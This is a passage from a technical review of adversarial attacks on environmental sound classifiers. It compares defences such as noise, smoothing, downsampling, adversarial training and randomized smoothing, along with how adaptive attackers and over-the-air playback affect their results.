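For attacks on waveform networks, Esmaeilpour and colleagues restored the correct labels with an even simpler remedy, multiplication by a small random number. They give no success rate, no range for the multiplier and no result for clean recordings.

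It is a curious result, because rescaling doesn't remove any of the perturbation. Multiplying x + r by s gives sx + sr, and the SNR stays exactly the same. A linear classifier with score w · x + b would give

s · w · (x + r) + b

If b is zero, no positive s can change the sign of the score, so the label stays the same. The remedy therefore works only if loudness itself can affect the network's label. An attacker could probably get around it by computing the perturbation at several volumes.

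### Smoothing and downsampling against Mirage and Mute

The attack on sound event detectors held up better against defences. *Mirage Fools the Ear, Mute Hides the Truth* tests four of them: downsampling the audio and converting it back (for example, from 44.1 to 16 kHz and back), adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, replacing each sample with the mean of three neighbouring samples, and replacing each sample with their median.

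| Defence | CRNN: success rate | CRNN: unintended edits | ATST-SED: success rate | ATST-SED: unintended edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8% | 5.2% | 91.8% | 0.7% |
| Downsampling | 72.0% | 4.9% | 50.9% | 1.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 80.3% | 9.3% | 80.9% | 1.2% |
| Mean smoothing | 70.6% | 4.9% | 62.9% | 0.9% |
| Median smoothing | 76.5% | 5.7% | 56.8% | 1.1% |

Downsampling reduced the attack's success on ATST-SED by 41 points, but the attack still succeeded on half of the intended cells. On the CRNN, no defence reduced the attack's success by more than about 11 points.

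Adding noise was the weakest defence here, although it was the best in Subramanian and colleagues' tests. The noise seems to have been too quiet. Judging by the SNRs before and after it was added, it was roughly 6 dB quieter than the perturbation on the CRNN and 9 dB quieter on ATST-SED during the three edited seconds. Louder noise might have worked, but it would also have disturbed the rest of the detector's output, since even this noise nearly doubled the unintended edits on the CRNN.

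The paper reports no results for unattacked recordings passed through the same defences, so readers can't tell how many real events downsampling would cause the classifier to miss.

### Through a loudspeaker and a room

A perturbation that reaches the classifier through the air undergoes several of these changes at once. If a loudspeaker plays the attacked file, the microphone receives

h ∗ (x + r) + n

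where h is the room's echo pattern, ∗ stands for convolution (adding up delayed, weakened copies of the sound), and n is background noise. The loudspeaker and microphone also boost some frequencies and cut others.

The task is harder if the attacker plays only the perturbation while a real siren sounds nearby. The two sounds then reach the microphone by different paths, and the attacker doesn't control the delay between them. Sound travels about 0.8 centimetres in one sample at 44,100 samples per second. At 10 kHz, moving the loudspeaker 1.7 centimetres further away turns each peak of the perturbation into a trough. With a universal perturbation, the attacker doesn't need to know the siren in advance, but must still make the perturbation work at any delay.

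Abdoli and colleagues report that their universal perturbations did not perform well over the air, unlike similar perturbations for images. They give no figures and don't describe the room or equipment. *SirenAttack* assumes that the attacker submits a file directly, which is realistic for a service that screens uploaded audio. It describes real-time playback as a more powerful attack but doesn't test it. In their 2019 study, Esmaeilpour and colleagues left playback to future work.

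Subramanian and colleagues' hall reverb test comes closest to a measurement, although they added the reverb by computer. Only 4.1% of attacked clips kept the attack's label under the reverb, so a targeted attack would nearly always have failed. But a third of the attacked clips were still misclassified, compared with 17% of clean clips under the same reverb, so an untargeted attack would have kept a small advantage.

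Playback through the air can't be relied on as a permanent defence. In 2018, Carlini and Wagner found that their perturbations for speech recognition did not survive playback, but they predicted that later research would produce ones that did. They had reason to expect this because other attacks on voice assistants, such as commands hidden in noise, already worked through a loudspeaker. Subramanian and colleagues note that by 2019 speech researchers had begun to simulate real-world distortion while computing the perturbation.

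### An attacker who plans for the defence

That method works against almost any change to the sound. Let T be the change that the defender applies, such as random noise, a random volume or a room's echo. An ordinary attack raises the loss J(x + r, y). An adaptive attack, one designed with the defence in mind, raises its average over many random draws of T:

average of J(T(x + r), y)

The attacker draws, say, 30 random noises, adds each to the attacked clip, computes 30 gradients and steps in the direction of their average. A change that helps with only one noise has little effect on the average, so the resulting perturbation works in most cases, though it may have to be louder. This takes 30 times as much computation.

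Some changes to the audio take less effort to get around. An attacker who expects resampling to 20 kHz can keep the perturbation below 10 kHz. MP3 compression rounds numbers, so the attacker needs to replace the rounding with a smooth approximation in the backward pass, as with 8-bit pictures. Alfonso Sallo and colleagues cite research on images in which this technique broke several defences that had appeared strong.

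Subramanian and colleagues' results hint at what planning could achieve. DeepFool and the untargeted Carlini–Wagner attack produced perturbations of about the same loudness, but Carlini–Wagner pushed clips much further past the decision boundary. With noise at 40 dB, 44% of the Carlini–Wagner examples kept the wrong label, compared with 16% for DeepFool. Confidence isn't the only factor, since only 32% of the L-BFGS examples kept the wrong label even though the classifier had given it an average probability of 0.98. But those examples were also about 5 dB quieter and came only from instrument recordings.

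Subramanian and colleagues also point out that an attacker could make the perturbations considerably louder before listeners were likely to notice.

None of these studies of environmental sound, including the Mirage and Mute tests and the rescaling result, tested an adaptive attack. Subramanian and colleagues used examples computed for undefended networks. The 73.7% is good evidence that ordinary noise disrupts an attack that doesn't account for it, but very weak evidence that noise would stop an attacker who knew about it.

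### Training on attacked examples

Adversarial training changes the network instead of the sound. In its full form, which Mądry and colleagues made standard for images, training looks for weights θ that minimise the loss under the worst perturbation within the budget:

minimise over θ: average of [ max over ‖r‖ ≤ ε of J(x + r, y; θ) ]

Each training step therefore contains a complete attack. With ten PGD steps, the network needs ten extra forward and backward passes for each batch of clips. Goodfellow and colleagues' cheaper version replaces the search with a single FGSM step and mixes clean and attacked examples:

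α · J(x, y) + (1 − α) · J(x′, y)

According to *Sok* (2024), a survey of the security of voice-controlled systems, both give the network less protection against kinds of attack it wasn't trained on, and training takes more resources.

Alfonso Sallo and colleagues ran the broadest test of this defence on environmental sounds. They used six image-recognition networks (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNets with 18, 34 and 56 layers) with Fourier and wavelet spectrograms as input, each with and without "tonnetz" features, which summarise the harmony in a sound. The six networks, four kinds of input and two datasets (ESC-50 and UrbanSound8K) gave 48 combinations.

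They trained on FGSM examples because stronger attacks would have taken too much time and memory. They tested with six other attacks: both versions of BIM, JSMA, DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner and a black-box attack that estimates gradients from queries. Testing with different attacks is a good feature of the study, since a network can learn to resist single-step examples and still be fooled by a longer search.

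The training is described less well. The researchers don't give the size of the FGSM perturbations. They say they added attacked spectrograms to the original ones, but the formula they say they used contains only the loss on attacked examples, which amounts to setting α to zero. A network trained only on attacked examples would probably lose more accuracy on clean ones than one trained on both.

### The loss on clean recordings

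Accuracy on clean recordings fell in all 48 cases, by figures from 6.89 to 29.12. The paper doesn't make clear whether these are percentage points or shares of the original accuracy. One passage calls them a percentage drop and another a drop ratio. The difference is not trivial:

| Network and input | Accuracy before | Reported drop | After, if points | After, if a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, ESC-50, Fourier | 67.8% | 6.89 | 60.9% | 63.2% |
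| ResNet-56, ESC-50, Fourier with tonnetz | 70.2% | 25.19 | 45.0% | 52.5% |
| ResNet-18, UrbanSound8K, wavelet with tonnetz | 88.8% | 29.12 | 59.6% | 62.9% |

On either reading, most networks lost a lot of accuracy, with an average drop of 14 without the tonnetz features and 22 with them. Before adversarial training, those features had changed clean accuracy by less than one percentage point on average, so they were a poor choice for a network that needed the defence.

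### What a limit of 3 allows

Alfonso Sallo and colleagues first attacked the trained networks with perturbations of Euclidean length 3 or less. The average attack scores, which may or may not be fooling rates, were between 49 and 59, whereas every attack on the original networks had scored above 90.

A length of 3 sounds large but isn't. The Fourier and wavelet spectrograms measured 1,568 by 768, or 1,204,224 values. Spread evenly, a length of 3 changes each value by

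3 / √1,204,224 ≈ 0.0027

The size of this change depends on the pixel scale, which the paper doesn't state. If pixels run from 0 to 1, the change is about 0.7 of one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit picture. If they run from 0 to 255, it is less than a three-hundredth of a step, and saving the picture would erase it. The settings don't resolve this, because the smallest BIM limit of 0.0015 suits a scale from 0 to 1, while a JSMA setting that goes up to 250 suits one from 0 to 255.

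The attacker doesn't have to spread the change evenly, either. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the same limit allows nine pixels to go from black to white, because √9 = 3. If they run from 0 to 255, it allows one pixel to change by three levels. The limit could therefore be moderately strict or almost prohibitive, and the scores can't show how well the networks would withstand a perturbation of a given loudness.

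### What remains without the limit

With no cap on size, and with settings again raised until the attacks reached the threshold, the score passed 90 for every network. This was almost certain to happen, because an attacker who can change a spectrogram as much as necessary can always turn it into another sound's spectrogram, whatever the network's training. The return to 90 therefore doesn't show that the defence failed, just as good performance under a tiny limit wouldn't show that it was secure.

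Fooling the trained networks took 1.37 to 2.89 times the perturbation needed for the original networks, with an average of 1.99 over the 48 combinations. That is an increase of 3 to 9 dB, and 6 dB on average. This increase is the useful measure of the gain, and it is the part that lasts when the limit is lifted.

An increase of 6 dB is small. If the same factor applied to audio, a perturbation 50 dB below the recording would rise to 44 dB below it, and listeners might still not notice it. But the factor comes from spectrogram images and may not apply to audio.

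The two tests also rank the networks differently. AlexNet had the lowest score within the limit in all eight combinations of dataset and input, but it never had the highest ratio. ResNet-56 had the highest ratio in four. This can happen because the ratio compares each network only with its own earlier version. If the perturbation needed to fool one network rises from 1 to 2.5, that network has a better ratio than one where it rises from 2 to 3, but it is still easier to fool.

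Tian and colleagues' attack succeeded on only 5% to 7% of clips for two adversarially trained networks, but it used other networks' gradients. An attacker with access to the trained network itself should do considerably better, so these low rates are weak evidence of a much stronger defence.

### Training against filters and on birdsong

Six years later, Dettmer and colleagues adversarially trained PaSST, a modern transformer, using their filter attack, which only turns frequency bands up or down. They trained a separate model for each limit from 0.1 to 1.0, in steps of 0.1, on each of three datasets including ESC-50. They then attacked every model at a range of limits.

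Training helped even at the smallest limits. Accuracy under attack still fell when the attacker exceeded the limit used in training, but it stayed above that of the untrained model on all three datasets, so some of the gain lasts beyond that limit. Clean accuracy fell slightly, and the loss stayed reasonable for models trained at small limits. Alfonso Sallo and colleagues found heavy losses, perhaps because the attack here is narrower, with only 128 adjustable gains per filter on PaSST. The network's earlier training on the wide range of sounds in AudioSet may also explain the difference.

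Training took up to ten times as long on the two larger datasets, speech commands and musical instruments, because every batch needed its own set of attacks.

Dettmer and colleagues trained and tested with the same attack, so the results don't show whether the models also resist added noise. ESC-50 remained the most vulnerable dataset, and with 1,200 training clips and one model per limit, part of the difference between neighbouring limits could be chance. The gains at the largest limits are especially doubtful. The attack's search already tended to miss the filter of zeros that erases the sound, and training may have made the search harder without making the model safer.

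Results on birdsong are less encouraging for attacks that can change every spectrogram value. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* reports training with a limit of 0.1 standard deviations. Against an attack on the labels with a limit of 0.01, a tenth as large, the ConvNeXt network had a robustness score of 0.10, compared with 0.02 after ordinary training, on a scale where 1 means no damage. A second network, AudioProtoPNet, reached 0.15 and also did better on clean recordings, but both networks still lost most of their performance under attack.

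Adversarial training may have another benefit. According to the bird study's title, it improved performance on recordings made under different conditions from the training data, so it evidently does not always reduce clean accuracy.

### A wavelet spectrogram and a support vector machine

Esmaeilpour and colleagues tried a different approach in 2019 and built a classifier that they hoped would be robust without any special training. A support vector machine (SVM) separates classes with the widest possible gap between them. Theirs never receives the raw picture:

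1. Convert the recording into wavelet spectrograms on three loudness scales, and recolour and sharpen them.
2. Compress each picture to its most important components, then smooth it with a small network trained to remove noise.
3. Describe patches of the picture with SURF, a hand-designed summary of local brightness changes.
4. Group the descriptions into clusters, and give the SVM each picture's distances from those clusters.

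They compared it with two convolutional networks and a plain linear SVM, averaging over three datasets and two types of input:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Fooling rate, attacks made for networks | Fooling rate, attacks made for SVMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 81.2% | 95.2% | 52.6% |
| AlexNet | 79.2% | 94.4% | 54.8% |
| Linear SVM | 64.5% | 66.7% | 93.8% |
| Wavelet-and-SVM classifier | 75.1% | 50.6% | 61.9% |

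The new classifier is six points less accurate than GoogLeNet and appears to halve the fooling rate, but the comparison of 95.2% with 50.6% is biased against the networks. The attacks in the third column used the gradients of AlexNet and GoogLeNet, so they were white-box attacks on those two networks but only transfer attacks on the SVMs.

Two attacks designed for SVMs are a better test of the new classifier, and they raised its fooling rate to 61.9%, but one of them flips labels in the training data and doesn't alter a recording. The other, the evasion attack, moves an example across the SVM's boundary and had fooling rates of 58% to 62%. Its description gives only the gradient of the SVM itself. Steps 3 and 4 block the gradient, so an attack on the whole chain would need either smooth substitutes for those steps or a search by queries, and Esmaeilpour and colleagues tried neither.

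The fooling rates also make the classifier look worse than it is, because they appear to include clips that it mislabelled before the attack. With wavelet input on ESC-50, the classifier mislabelled 39.6% of clean clips, and the four attacks designed for neural networks had fooling rates of 46% to 50%. Those attacks therefore added only 6 to 10 percentage points of error.

Removing the smoothing network lowered robustness by 6 to 9 points and accuracy by 8 points. This is consistent with the results for simple smoothing on Mirage and Mute and, as in those cases, the benefit may not hold against an attacker who plans for the smoothing.

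### Guarantees

None of these defences comes with a proof, so every robust accuracy measured for them is only an upper bound.

Randomized smoothing can supply a proof. The defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the clip, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If the true probability of that label under noise is at least p, with p above one half, no perturbation shorter than

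R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so p = 0.99 gives 2.33. In practice the defender estimates p from the copies, and the guarantee holds with high confidence instead of certainty. Unlike a single dose of noise, it covers adaptive attacks too.

The guarantee is small for long recordings. For a five-second clip of 220,500 samples with an RMS of 0.1, adding noise 20 dB below the recording means σ is 0.01. Even if 99% of the noisy copies get the same label, R is only 0.023. The clip's L2 norm is about 47, so the guarantee covers only perturbations at least 66 dB below the recording. Subramanian and colleagues' untargeted attacks succeeded at around 50 dB. To cover those, σ would have to be 0.064, which puts the noise only 4 dB below the recording, and 99% of the noisy copies would still need to get the same label.

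A spectrogram has fewer values than a waveform, and adding the noise there gives a guarantee about changes to the spectrogram rather than the waveform. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) studies this choice of representation in certifying audio classifiers.

Dettmer and colleagues suggest using verification software to try to prove that no perturbation in a given range changes the label, but they leave this to future work. It may be easier to start with filters, because a proof for PaSST would have to cover 128 gains instead of 220,500 samples.
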